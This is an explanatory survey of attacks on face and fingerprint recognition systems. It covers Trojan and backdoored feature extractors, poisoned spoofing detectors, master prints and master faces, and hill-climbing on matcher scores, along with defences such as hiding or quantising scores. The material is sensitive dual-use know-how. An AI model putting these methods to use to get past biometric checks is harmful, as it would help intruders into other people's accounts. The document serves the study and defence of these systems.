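# Attacks on face and fingerprint recognition: Trojan feature extractors, synthetic features and spoofing

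## How biometric recognition works and where it can be attacked

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people by physical or behavioural traits, such as the face, fingerprint, iris and voice. Phones use it to unlock, banks to approve payments and border agencies to check travellers, and India's Aadhaar programme has enrolled more than a billion people. Users can't forget a fingerprint as they can a password. However, Adler points out in *Biometric System Security* that biometric traits are not secret, because anyone can photograph a face or record a voice without consent, and that a person cannot replace a stolen one.

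Attackers can fool a face or fingerprint recognition system with a printed photograph or a moulded finger. They can also tamper with the data as it moves through the system, or train a neural network to mistake one person for another. Each method exploits a different component.

### From a face or a finger to a decision

*Biometric Template Security* (Jain, Nandakumar and Nagar, 2008) lists five components of a typical biometric system: a sensor, a feature extractor, a template database, a matcher and a decision module.

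Suppose a customer registers their face with a bank, a step called enrolment. The phone's camera, which is the sensor, takes a picture. The feature extractor, today usually a neural network, turns the cropped and straightened face into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 512). The network has been trained to give similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The bank stores the embedding under the customer's name as the template. Months later, the customer looks into the camera again and claims the same name, a step called verification. The extractor computes a new embedding, the matcher scores its similarity to the template, and the decision module accepts the customer if the score reaches a fixed threshold.

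For embeddings the usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one draws them as arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding has only three numbers, and that the customer's template is (2, 1, 2) and the new embedding is (2, 2, 1). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each has length √9 = 3, so the similarity is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.6, the system accepts the customer. A stranger whose face produces (1, −2, 2) scores (2 − 2 + 4) / 9, or about 0.44, and the system refuses. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would have refused the customer, which is a false non-match, and with a threshold of 0.4 it would have accepted the stranger, which is a false match.

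Fingerprint recognition follows the same steps with different features. The reader captures an image of the ridges, and the extractor lists the position and direction of each minutia, a point where a ridge ends or splits. Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues (2006), in *Hill-Climbing and Brute-Force Attacks on Biometric Systems*, found an average of 38 minutiae per print in the images they used. Two prints of the same finger rarely give the same list. Jain and colleagues show a pair from different days that have 33 and 26 minutiae, with only 16 in common.

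A fingerprint matcher therefore has to tolerate shifts, rotation and missing points. The matcher in software from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) records the distance and relative directions of pairs of minutiae within each print. It then looks for pairs that agree across the two prints and links them into clusters. Larger clusters produce higher scores.

Choosing a threshold means trading wrong acceptances against wrong refusals. Martinez-Diaz and colleagues tested NIST's matcher on 150 fingers from 75 people, with the threshold at a score of 35. The false match rate, the share of comparisons between different fingers that the system wrongly accepted, was 0.10%, or about 22 of 22,350. The false non-match rate, the share of genuine comparisons that it wrongly refused, was 3.33%, or 45 of 1,350. Older papers call these errors false accepts and false rejects. A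 prototype smart-card matcher did much worse on the same fingers, with a false match rate of 0.16% and a false non-match rate of 17.33%.

A revision of NIST's identity guidelines lowered the maximum false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. This rate measures how often a system accepts zero-effort impostors, who present an ordinary sample of their own and hope for a false match. It doesn't cover impostors who use a mask or have changed the software, so a system with an excellent false match rate can still be easy to fool.

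The figure is also an average over people who differ a good deal. *Biometrics 101* (Bolle, Connell and colleagues, 2002) describes these differences with animal names borrowed from speech recognition. "Goats" are people whom a system often fails to recognise, "wolves" are good at imitating others, and "lambs" are easy to imitate, so an attacker who can choose a victim will look for a lamb.

In one-to-many identification, the person doesn't claim a name, so the system searches a whole database instead of making a one-to-one comparison. Every extra template adds a chance of a false match. Bolle and colleagues describe how designers shorten the search, for instance by comparing only people with the right surname or only fingerprints with the right overall pattern. Identification also attracts a different sort of attacker. The ISO/IEC vocabulary presented by Busch (2017) distinguishes the impostor,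 who wants to match someone else's template, from the identity concealer, such as someone on a police watchlist, who wants to avoid matching their own. The concealer has the easier task because, as Adler notes, they only need to change the features enough to confuse the system, whereas an impostor has to match a particular target.

Both modes usually rely on open-set recognition, in which the people to be recognised were not in the training data. A bank can add a new customer by storing one more embedding, without retraining its network. This would not work with a classifier that can only choose among the names in its training set. Open-set recognition also affects attackers, because the extractor has no output label for their victim.

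### The eight points of attack

Ratha, Connell and Bolle looked for security holes in this pipeline in *An analysis of minutiae matching strength* (2001), and were most concerned about unattended remote uses such as online shopping. The table follows the numbering of the eight points of attack in their model, and its last column lists what an attacker would need at each point.

| Point | What the attacker does | Access required |
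|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensor | Presents a fake trait, such as a moulded finger or a mask | Physical reach of the sensor and a likeness of the victim's trait; no access to software |
| 2. Link from sensor to extractor | Replays an old recording or feeds in an artificial image | Control of the cable, the connection or the device that holds the camera |
| 3. Feature extractor | Replaces it with a Trojan that outputs predetermined features | Power to change the extractor's software, or a place in its supply chain |
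| 4. Link from extractor to matcher | Swaps the genuine features for synthetic ones | Power to write to this link, and knowledge of the feature format |
| 5. Matcher | Replaces it with a program that outputs a chosen score | Power to change the matcher's software |
| 6. Template database | Alters, adds or exchanges templates | Write access to the database, or an accomplice who runs enrolment |
| 7. Link from database to matcher | Changes a template on its way to the matcher | Power to write to this link, and knowledge of the template format |
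| 8. Final decision | Overrides the yes or no | Power to write to the link between the matcher and the application |

Only the attack on the sensor works entirely from outside the system. The other attacks require access to the system's hardware, software or connections, or help from someone who has that access.

At point 3 the attacker compromises only the feature extractor, leaving the camera, the matcher and the database alone. Bolle and colleagues, a team that includes all three inventors of the model, describe a Trojan extractor that produces features of the attacker's choosing "at some given time or under some specific condition". Because it behaves normally the rest of the time, it can stay in place for years, whereas an extractor that always output the victim's features would lock out every other user within minutes and prompt an investigation.

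The attacker first obtains the victim's features, perhaps from a stolen template, or from a photograph and a copy of the same extractor. At the door, the attacker claims to be the victim and presents their own face. The Trojan extractor discards the features of that face and sends the victim's to the matcher. The matcher works correctly and reports a high score, and the log shows an ordinary acceptance. Liveness detection, the automatic check for fakes at the sensor, doesn't stop this attack because the face in front of the camera is live.

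If the Trojan is active during enrolment, the system stores whatever features the extractor outputs, so a false template may remain in the database even after an administrator has removed the Trojan. For this reason, Bolle and colleagues want enrolment to be more secure than everyday authentication and to take place under trusted supervision.

In an attack at point 4, the extractor works correctly, but the attacker changes its output before it reaches the matcher. The matcher may receive exactly the same numbers as in the Trojan attack, so the two attacks can't be distinguished from its input. The link is hard to tap where the extractor and matcher run inside one chip, but Bolle and colleagues considered the threat "very real" where a reader sends minutiae to a remote matcher. The smart card system that Martinez-Diaz and colleagues tested is also exposed, because the card holds the template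 and the matcher but an external program has to extract the minutiae and send them in. If the matcher reveals its scores, the attacker can start without the victim's features, using a program that makes up sets of minutiae and improves them step by step.

The two attacks need different defences. A designer can encrypt the features to prevent tampering on the link, but Jain and colleagues warn that an attacker may record an encrypted message and send it again later. Time stamps, or a fresh challenge that the sender must answer each time, prevent such a replay. These measures do not stop a Trojan extractor, because it sits at the legitimate end of the link and will encrypt and time-stamp its false features. Jain and colleagues recommend defending against Trojan extractors with secure code execution or special hardware that enforces it.

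Later work has regrouped and extended the original eight points. Jain and colleagues sort them into four groups: the user interface, the links, the software modules and the template database. Bolle and colleagues extend the list to eleven by adding the enrolment process, a further channel and the protected application itself. Their numbering differs from the original from point 6 onwards, so "attack 6" can mean different things in different papers. Adler describes ten stages, including some that the original omits. One is the identity claim, which a forged birth certificate can corrupt before any sensor is used. Another is segmentation, the step that finds the face in the picture; a person who covers one eye may escape a detector that expects two. A third is quality control, where an attacker may try to get a poor image enrolled and so create a "lamb", a user who is easy to impersonate.

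The attack diagram in the current international framework for presentation attacks goes back to the IBM group, as Busch (2017) acknowledges in a set of slides. *Impersonation Attacks on Biometric Systems* (Gomez-Barrero, 2025) still uses a similar diagram.

### What neural networks changed

In 2001, a Trojan feature extractor was a program that someone had rewritten to include a secret condition. An auditor could in principle find that condition in the code, and comparing the program with the manufacturer's original would reveal the change.

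A neural extractor consists of a small amount of ordinary code and a file with millions of weights, the numbers that the network has learned. No programmer writes the rule that turns a face into an embedding, and nobody can work it out by inspecting the weights. An attacker can therefore put a Trojan in the weights without changing the surrounding software, either by editing the weights or by poisoning the training data, which means adding altered examples that teach the network the unwanted behaviour along with the useful kind. If the poisoning took place before the manufacturer released the model, comparing the installed file with the original will not reveal the Trojan, because both contain it. Many companies start from a network that somebody else has trained, so the attacker may never need access to the target system.

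Researchers call this sort of Trojan a backdoor, and the pattern or object that activates it a trigger. According to the documentation of TrojAI, a software package for research on such attacks, an attacker wants a trigger that is rare in normal operation, so that testing does not activate the backdoor, and that the attacker can produce at will. The network should behave normally without the trigger.

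In 2008, Jain and colleagues described a hypothetical programming error that makes a matcher always accept one particular input. Real faces and fingers almost never produce that input, so the flaw does not show in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows about it can use that input to gain access. A backdoor is a deliberate version of the same flaw, and normal accuracy tests miss it for the same reason.

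Recent work shows that a backdoor can be placed in the spoofing detector as well as in the feature extractor. *FIDA* (2026) puts one into a face encoder, the part of a network that produces the features, and reports high attack success rates with otherwise normal performance. The attacks were tested only on digital images; tests using make-up or accessories in front of a real camera are still planned. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) targets the detector that decides, before recognition begins, whether the camera is seeing a live face or a photograph. With a backdoor there, an attacker could impersonate the victim by holding up a photograph, without altering the extractor.

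### Where and when the attacker acts

Four terms recur in this field, and they overlap more than their separate literatures suggest.

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the sensor a fake or altered trait during recognition or enrolment, such as a moulded finger, a printed photo, a video on a screen or a mask. The framework standard from ISO/IEC (2023) covers only attacks at the capture device.

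An injection attack happens at the same moment but behind the sensor. The attacker feeds an image or video into the data stream, so the system processes a scene its camera never captured. This is point 2 of the IBM model, and standards bodies now address it separately. A European specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers definitions, countermeasures and test plans, and ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* proposes an international document with the same scope. NIST's current identity guidelines include requirements for detecting injection, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

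An attacker can use the same material for a presentation attack or an injection attack. In one of Gomez-Barrero's examples, an attacker steals a fingerprint template and reconstructs an image from it. The attacker can then make the image into a physical object and put it on the reader, which is a presentation attack, or send the image straight to the extractor, which is an injection attack.

An adversarial example is an input altered so that an unmodified model produces the wrong output. The attacker prepares the alteration in advance, often using a copy of the model or a similar one, and exploits weaknesses left by ordinary training. According to Adler, someone who knows how a biometric feature extractor works can design details into a sample that make the extractor compute the wrong features.

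In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the weights before the system goes into service. Someone must then show the trigger at recognition. An observer at the camera could not tell whether a pair of patterned glasses was a trigger that the attacker had made the network respond to, or an adversarial example, which exploits a flaw in a network nobody has tampered with.

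A single attack can need both a route into the system (presentation or injection) and a way to make the model get the input wrong (an adversarial example or a backdoor). Liveness detection may catch a printed trigger but miss the same trigger in an injected image, and a check on the video stream does not stop a live person wearing glasses that fool the model.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers study these attacks with very different methods, and a success rate means little without the method behind it.

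Calculations start from a measured error rate and can estimate, for example, the chance of a false match after many guesses. They are quick and exact, but their results depend on assumptions about how independent the guesses are. Simulations run an attack in software against a real matcher and a set of stored images. They can show how many attempts an attacker needs after getting access to a link, but not how the attacker would get that access. A security proof covers a narrower case but rules out every attacker of a stated kind, including those using methods nobody has thought of yet, as long as the real features and the real attacker fit the mathematical description.

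In a training experiment, researchers plant a backdoor in their own network and measure the attack success rate and ordinary accuracy. This can show that a backdoor is possible with a given degree of control over training, but not that anyone has put one in a product. In experiments with people, volunteers wear glasses, make-up or masks in front of real cameras, where an attack that worked on digital files may fail because of lighting or angle. These experiments usually involve few volunteers.

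Independent tests apply the same attacks to many products under the same rules, so the products can be compared, at least for the fakes the laboratory chose to make. Audits examine a single product as its manufacturer sells it and can find an unprotected cable or a careless setting that no laboratory model would contain. Fraud records are the only direct evidence of what criminals do, but they omit unnoticed attempts, which could include every use of a well-made backdoor.

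## Calculating the odds of a false match

The simplest attack on a biometric system is to present one ordinary face or finger after another until one matches. Its chance of success depends only on the false match rate (FMR) and the number of tries, so a designer can calculate it without running the attack. This zero-effort rate is also the baseline for more sophisticated attacks. If the attacker knows nothing about the victim, a more sophisticated attack is only worthwhile if it succeeds more often than this.

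### Guessing with ordinary samples

Take a face recognition system with an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the highest that NIST's guidelines now allow. The first stranger fails to match with probability 1 − 0.0001 = 0.9999. If the second stranger's chances don't depend on the first's, both fail with probability 0.9999 × 0.9999. After n strangers, the probability that all of them have failed is (1 − FMR)^n, so the probability of at least one false match is

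1 − (1 − FMR)^n

At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, an attacker who makes 30 independent tries has a chance of 1 − 0.9999^30 = 0.0030, or about 0.3%, of at least one false match. Multiplying 30 by the FMR gives almost the same answer, but this shortcut overestimates the chance when the number of tries is large. For 10,000 tries it gives 100%, while the actual chance is 63%.

*Defining Security Limits in Biometrics* (Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues, 2025) treats the FMR as a security level, much as cryptographers treat key length. An attacker needs 1/FMR tries on average, here 10,000, which is about the same as for a four-digit PIN. That is 13 bits of security, whereas modern encryption aims for at least 128. The paper concludes that current biometric systems fall short of the required level even with small databases. The comparison with encryption is fair if the attacker has stolen a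 database and can test guesses on a private computer. At a phone or a door, 13 bits can be enough if the system stops the guessing early.

Apple allows five failed matches before its devices ask for a passcode. It puts the chance that a random person could unlock a device at less than 1 in 50,000 for its fingerprint reader and less than 1 in a million for its face recognition. Trying five strangers' fingers would therefore have at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of unlocking a device. Enrolling more fingers weakens the protection, because each adds another template that a stranger's finger could match. With five enrolled, Apple's figure rises to 1 in 10,000 per try, or about 1 in 2,000 for five tries. The five-try odds also depend on the device enforcing the limit, and IT Brew's *Researchers brute force fingerprints but passwordless momentum continues* (2023) describes engineers who got past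 such a limit on off-the-shelf smartphones.

A limit on attempts per account does little to protect a company with many accounts. Someone who tries five faces on each of 10,000 accounts, at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, will get into five of them on average without exceeding any limit. Durbet and colleagues compare this to password spraying, in which an attacker tries one common password on many users.

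One-to-many identification lowers the attacker's median number of tries to about 0.69 / (N × FMR), where N is the number of people in the database. With 10,000 people and an FMR of 1 in a million, 69 tries give the attacker an even chance. The users of such a database also match each other by accident. At the same FMR, about 1,180 people form nearly 700,000 pairs, which gives an even chance that at least one pair matches.

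The FMR is an estimate, so all these calculations share its uncertainty. For the 0.10% measured on NIST's fingerprint matcher, the formula that Durbet and colleagues use gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.14%. The true uncertainty is larger because the same fingers appear in many of the comparisons.

The formula also assumes that the tries are independent. Thirty photographs of one person aren't thirty independent tries, because the extractor gives them similar embeddings. If the first misses by a wide margin, the rest probably will too. The chance of a false match also varies from person to person. Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) warns that the odds are different for twins, for siblings who look alike and for children under 13, whose faces may not yet have developed distinct features. Most importantly, the formula assumes that the attacker picks samples at random. An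 attacker who knows which samples match unusually many people can do better.

### Guessing minutiae

Early estimates for fingerprints put the odds of a false match far lower. Ratha and colleagues (2001) calculated the chance that an invented set of minutiae would match a stored print. *Wolf Attack Probability* (Une, Otsuka and Imai, 2007) restates their assumptions. The image is 300 by 300 pixels, and a ridge with its neighbouring valley takes up 15 pixels, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 possible sites. A minutia can point in one of four directions. Both the stored print and the invented one have 40 minutiae, and the matcher accepts the invented one if at least 25 agree in position and direction. Under these assumptions, a random guess succeeds with a probability of about 2^−80, or 1 in 10^24.

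NIST's matcher, by contrast, wrongly accepted about one finger in 1,000, or roughly 2^−10. The first number assumes an attacker who scatters points at random, and hardly any of the resulting patterns resemble a fingerprint. NIST's number is for an attacker who presents somebody else's finger, and fingers have a good deal in common. For example, neighbouring ridges run side by side, so nearby minutiae tend to point in related directions. The tolerance built into a practical matcher also lets more patterns match than the grid suggests.

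A sensible attacker would therefore try a collection of real prints rather than search the 2^80 combinations. Tams (2013) similarly concluded in *Attacks and Countermeasures in Fingerprint Based Biometric Cryptosystems* that false matches remain a very serious risk for systems that store fingerprints in protected form, even where guessing minutiae is impractical.

Une and colleagues found that the estimate of 2^−80 is fragile even for invented minutiae. It assumes that the attacker submits exactly 40 of them, but nothing in the matching rule requires this. If the attacker fills all 400 sites, every stored minutia has a counterpart in the right place, and only the directions remain to chance. Each direction agrees with probability 1/4, so the probability that at least 25 of 40 agree is

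Σ (t = 25 to 40) C(40, t) × (1/4)^t × (3/4)^(40−t) ≈ 2^−21

where C(40, t) is the number of ways to choose t minutiae from 40. That is about 1 in 2 million. If the matcher asks for only 10 agreements, the attack succeeds more than half the time. Ratha and colleagues had anticipated overfilled prints and replied that a system could easily detect and reject them. Une and colleagues grant that this may be so, but they want to know how strong the matcher is without such help.

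"Wolf Attack Probability: A New Security Measure in Biometric Authentication Systems" applies the old term "wolf" to any input that matches several people's templates. It proposes rating a system by its wolf attack probability, the share of templates that the most successful input matches. The false match rate (FMR) can't reveal a wolf because it averages over inputs as well as templates.

Une and colleagues give an extreme example from a finger-vein matcher, which labelled each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous and counted clashes between vein and background. An image made up entirely of ambiguous pixels produces no clashes, so it matches every user. They found this wolf in the matcher alone and did not show that the system's feature extractor could produce such an image.

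### Fingerprints that match many people

Milder wolves exist because people's features are unevenly spread. If we picture embeddings as points on a sphere, a sample matches everyone whose template lies within a circle around it, and the matcher's threshold sets the size of the circle. Among 10,000 people, at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the average circle contains 10 people, but a circle over a crowded spot might contain 100 and another might be empty. If the templates were evenly spaced, every circle would contain about the same number of people, and a carefully chosen sample would do no better than a random one.

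Roy, Memon and Ross point out in *MasterPrint* (2017) that fingerprint sensors on phones are too small to capture a whole fingertip, so phones store several partial prints of each finger and accept a match with any of them. This makes a false match more likely, because a partial print has fewer distinguishing details and each try gives the attacker many chances to match.

NYU Tandon's *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?* describes a team that used the PIN 1234, which is correct about 4% of the time, as its benchmark. The team searched 8,200 partial prints for ones that matched different people's fingers as often, and found an average of 92 candidates per batch. *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation* (2019) defines a MasterPrint as a partial print that matches more than 4% of the users in a database, and proposes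 a matcher less prone to such false matches.

Roy and colleagues also built synthetic MasterPrints, but only as lists of minutiae. To use one, an attacker would have to insert it into the link between extractor and matcher or reconstruct an image from it. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) produced complete images in *DeepMasterPrints*. They trained a neural network to generate fingerprint images, then used an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the best candidates, to find an image that matched as many fingers as possible. They scored candidates on half of a set of 720 fingers, each with 12 partial prints, and tested the best ones on the other half.

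The table shows the share of people matched. The last row is calculated from the formula above, for an ordinary print that gets 12 independent chances to match.

| Prints presented | FMR 0.01% | FMR 0.1% | FMR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MasterPrint | 1.88% | 6.60% | 33.40% |
| Five MasterPrints in turn | 6.88% | 30.69% | 77.92% |
| One DeepMasterPrint | 1.11% | 22.50% | 76.67% |
| One ordinary print (calculated) | 0.12% | 1.2% | 11.4% |

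At an FMR of 0.1%, which Bontrager and colleagues consider realistic, a single image matched 22.5% of the people. That is 225 times the FMR, but this comparison overstates the gain because any print gets 12 chances to match each person. Compared with the 1.2% calculated for 12 chances, the gain is still large, at about 19-fold.

The same approach worked less well on two matchers that the search had not used. At an FMR of 0.1%, an image resembling a phone sensor's scan matched 2.78% of people on one and 3.61% on the other. An image resembling an inked print matched 23.06% on the older matcher but only 0.83% on the newer. All these tests used image files, not moulded DeepMasterPrints pressed onto a phone.

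An attacker with several tries needs prints that match different people. *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022) therefore selects prints as a set, scoring the set by how many people match at least one of its prints.

### Master faces

Researchers soon applied the method to faces, using a network that generates realistic portraits. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) reported the first master faces, made in less than a day on an ordinary computer. A follow-up, *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021), suggested that such faces come from dense areas of the embedding space.

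In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021), Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf used fewer than ten faces to match over 40% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photographs, on three recognition systems. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) reports that in some cases a single face matched more than 20%.

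If that held for real products, a few pictures would open a large share of all accounts. Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested the published pictures from both groups on six recent recognition models and three larger sets of photographs. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the average master face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, while an ordinary face should match about 0.1%. The similarity scores also looked just like those of zero-effort impostors.

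Terhörst and colleagues attribute the earlier results to the design of the experiments. The recognition models dated from 2009 to 2017, the test sets were small, and for the 40% result Shmelkin and colleagues had tuned the faces on the same model and people they used for testing. The choice of model seems to have mattered most. Both groups had used large parts of LFW to make their master faces, yet on the newer models those faces did no better on LFW than on the other collections.

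They also offered a theoretical reason for optimism. If a model separates people perfectly, so that no two of them match each other, only a limited number can fit inside a master face's circle, while the number who fit on the whole sphere grows much faster as the embedding gets longer. In their example, a master face can cover at most 12.5% of people with two numbers per embedding and 7.5% with three. They calculated coverage only up to ten numbers and extrapolated that it becomes negligible with the 128 or 512 of a real embedding. The argument's weakness is that perfect separation would mean an FMR of zero, which real models don't achieve.

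### Covering the embedding space

The retest showed that old master faces fail on new models, but not whether master faces made for a new model would work. Terhörst and colleagues acknowledged that they might. An outsider normally has no copy of the target's model to use in making them, but *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026), by Paik, Hwang and two colleagues at Hanyang University in Seoul, found that the attacker can often rent one.

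Many companies send their customers' pictures to a commercial recognition service such as Amazon Rekognition, and which service they use is often public. The attacker buys access to the same service and uses it to score pairs of faces from public photo collections. This cost about $100 for Amazon. The attacker doesn't need to have a picture of the victim, know the company's threshold or access its computers. The company's login returns only a yes or no and allows a limited number of tries.

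Paik and Hwang treat the task as a coverage problem. An attacker with five tries, for example, wants to place five circles on the sphere so that they contain as many people as possible. Finding the perfect arrangement is impractical, but a simple rule works well. The attacker first chooses the circle that contains the most people, then repeatedly chooses the one that contains the most people not yet covered. A second circle over the same area would add few new people, so the next one goes to another crowded area. For a given list of candidate circles, a classical theorem guarantees that this rule achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. The search needs only the distances between embeddings, which the attacker can work out from the purchased scores. Another program then uses similarity scores to turn the chosen points into face images, a technique that others had developed for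 rebuilding enrolled faces.

They tested budgets of 5, 10 and 30 tries on three open models and on Amazon's service. The table gives results on LFW for Amazon and for ElasticFace, one of the open models. "Random faces" is the measured success of a zero-effort impostor with the same number of tries.

| System | Tries | FMR | Random faces | Chosen faces | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.054% | 0.441% | 8.17× |
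| ElasticFace | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 0.076% | 9.50× |
| ElasticFace | 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.325% | 1.685% | 5.18× |
| ElasticFace | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.050% | 0.211% | 4.22× |
| Amazon | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.049% | 0.143% | 2.92× |
| Amazon | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.046% | 6.57× |
| Amazon | 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.294% | 0.817% | 2.78× |
| Amazon | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.041% | 0.114% | 2.78× |

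For random faces, the simple formula is accurate. It predicts a rate of 0.3% for 30 tries at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and the measured rates are 0.325% and 0.294%. Choosing the faces raises the rate on ElasticFace to 1.685%, the same effect as loosening the threshold to an FMR of about 1 in 1,800.

The headline gain of 9.5 times came from five tries at an FMR of 1 in 100,000 on ElasticFace, and it is based on very few matches. LFW contains 13,233 photographs, so the 0.076% that matched amounts to ten at most. On a second collection, with the same model and settings, the gain was 4 times. Amazon's gains ranged from 1.75 to 6.57 times across both collections. The results at 1 in 10,000 vary less and are a better guide. Those gains were roughly 5 to 8 times on ElasticFace and 2 to 3 times on Amazon.

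The gain comes partly from the improved search and partly from access to the right model. Paik and Hwang also made faces on a different model and tried them on the same targets. With 30 tries at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, these faces matched 1.183% of LFW on ElasticFace and 0.468% on Amazon, which is better than random faces but worse than faces tailored to the target. With five tries on Amazon, they did slightly worse than random faces. The finding that master faces don't carry over to other models is therefore too strong, though it is nearly right for Amazon.

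The images made for Amazon look like white men, but they also matched women and people who aren't white, because a match depends on the position of the embedding, not on what a human sees. A guard comparing one of these images with a photo of the person it matched would notice the difference at once.

In identification, a small chance of a false match grows quickly because each face is compared with many people. Suppose a door compares each visitor with 100 enrolled employees, using the ElasticFace threshold for an FMR of 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one of 30 random faces would open the door is about 28%. For the 30 chosen faces, it is about 82%. A careful designer would set a stricter threshold for such a door.

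These results are for image files. Paik and Hwang did not attack a working product, and an attacker would still need a presentation or injection attack to use the images against one. The systems were also unmodified. An attacker who can interfere with training could plant a backdoor that makes a master face work far better.

Paik and Hwang propose that recognition services defend themselves by adding random noise to the scores they return, since small errors make an attacker's map of the embedding space inaccurate. They haven't tested this, but they suspect that a similar effect already protects Amazon, because an attacker must first convert its scores into similarities and the conversion is imperfect. They also urge companies to be more careful about disclosing which service they use.

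A company can lower the odds of a false match without its supplier's help by allowing fewer tries or tightening the threshold. On ElasticFace, moving from an FMR of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 cut the success rate of 30 chosen faces from 1.685% to 0.211%. The rate of wrong refusals rose only from 0.3% to 0.4% on LFW, but from 4.1% to 6.3% on a harder set of photographs taken at different ages.

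## Simulated attacks that build synthetic features from scores or templates

Guessing is slow when the attacker learns only that each guess was rejected. Many matchers, however, also report a similarity score. An attacker who can submit features and read the scores can start with an invented set and improve it by checking which wrong guesses come closer. An attacker who has stolen a template can use it to reconstruct an image of the face or finger. Researchers have studied both attacks mainly in simulation, with real matchers and stored images.

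### Hill climbing

In hill climbing, the attacker submits synthetic features to the matcher, changes them slightly and submits them again. The attacker keeps the change if the score rises and undoes it otherwise, and repeats this until the score reaches the matcher's threshold.

Suppose a stored print has six minutiae at positions the attacker knows, each pointing in one of eight directions. The score is the number of directions the attacker guesses correctly, and the system accepts only a score of 6. There are 8^6 = 262,144 combinations, so an attacker who learns only whether each guess was accepted needs about 131,000 guesses on average.

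Now suppose the matcher returns the score, and the first guess scores 1. The attacker turns the first minutia and the score stays at 1, so both the old and new directions are wrong. Another turn raises the score to 2, so the attacker leaves that minutia alone. Turning the second minutia lowers the score to 1, so its original direction was right. No minutia needs more than seven changes, so the attacker gets in after at most 1 + 6 × 7 = 43 submissions.

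The score lets the attacker solve six small problems one after another instead of one huge problem. Real matchers are harder to attack this way because the positions are also unknown, the minutiae affect each other's contribution to the score, and the search can get stuck below the threshold with a set of minutiae that no small change improves.

### Two fingerprint studies

Uludag (2006), in *Secure Biometric Systems*, extended an attack first published with Anil Jain in 2004. The target was a matcher enrolled with the right index fingers of 160 people, with a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% and a false non-match rate of 12.4%. The attack program submitted 100 random sets of minutiae, kept the highest-scoring one and then altered it one minutia at a time. It broke into all 160 accounts, after 182 tries on average and 531 at most. An attacker presenting other people's real prints would have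 needed about 1,000 tries on average. Twenty reruns with different random numbers gave averages between 181 and 210.

In one account, the best of the 100 random sets scored 5.6. The best score rose to 8.6 after 150 tries, 10.5 after 175 and 13.3 after 192, above the threshold of 12.22. Only five of the accepted set's ten minutiae matched any of the 16 in the victim's template. Across all accounts, about seven minutiae matched on average, compared with 13.5 when the legitimate user presented a finger. The attack therefore recovers just enough of a fingerprint to pass the matcher. Uludag suggests requiring more matching minutiae, which would also reject more legitimate users.

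The 2004 version needed 271 tries on average. The improvement came from public fingerprint images, which show where minutiae tend to lie in loops, whorls and other common patterns.

Martinez-Diaz and colleagues tested the original hill-climbing method on NIST's matcher and a prototype smart card, using the 150 fingers described earlier. They compared it with brute force, in which the attacker submits real minutiae sets from other people. At the chosen thresholds, brute force needs an average of 1,000 tries on the NIST matcher and about 640 on the card. The table shows how many accounts hill climbing had opened after that many tries and by the time the researchers stopped it.

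| Matcher and attack | Average tries for brute force | Opened within that number | Opened by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST software, original attack | 1,000 | 2 of 150 | 64 of 150 |
| NIST software, adapted attack | 1,000 | 40 of 150 | 143 of 150 |
| Smart card, adapted attack | 640 | 123 of 150 | 146 of 150 |

The formula for repeated guesses gives brute force about a 63% chance of success within its average number of tries. The adapted attack did worse on the NIST matcher (27%) and better on the card (82%). Hill climbing doesn't require a collection of real prints, whereas brute force requires more than a thousand of them.

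The card's small processor probably explains much of the difference, because it has to run a simpler matching algorithm. Small shifts in a minutia's position hardly changed the card's score, and synthetic sets with fewer minutiae than a normal print worked well on the card but less well on the NIST matcher. The card's algorithm is secret, so Martinez-Diaz and colleagues could only infer this explanation from the card's behaviour. They also adapted the attacks using the same 150 fingers they report results on, so the rates may be somewhat optimistic.

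The gap between 160 out of 160 accounts and 2 out of 150 shows how much an attack's success depends on the matcher. Uludag had simplified the thesis's matcher by removing ridge information that the original used.

### Hiding or blurring the scores

The obvious defence is to stop giving the attacker useful scores. Uludag made the matcher return a random number below the threshold whenever it rejected an attempt. The same attack then failed on all 160 accounts, even with 1,200 tries each. But a system can then no longer make decisions by combining this score with another, such as one from a face matcher.

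A milder version is score quantisation, reporting scores only in coarse steps. If the matcher in the toy example rounded down to multiples of three, an attacker with one correct direction would see a score of 0. Five of the 42 single changes would correct a second direction, but none would raise the visible score. The attacker would have to change two minutiae at once, and only 10 of the 735 double changes would bring the score to 3.

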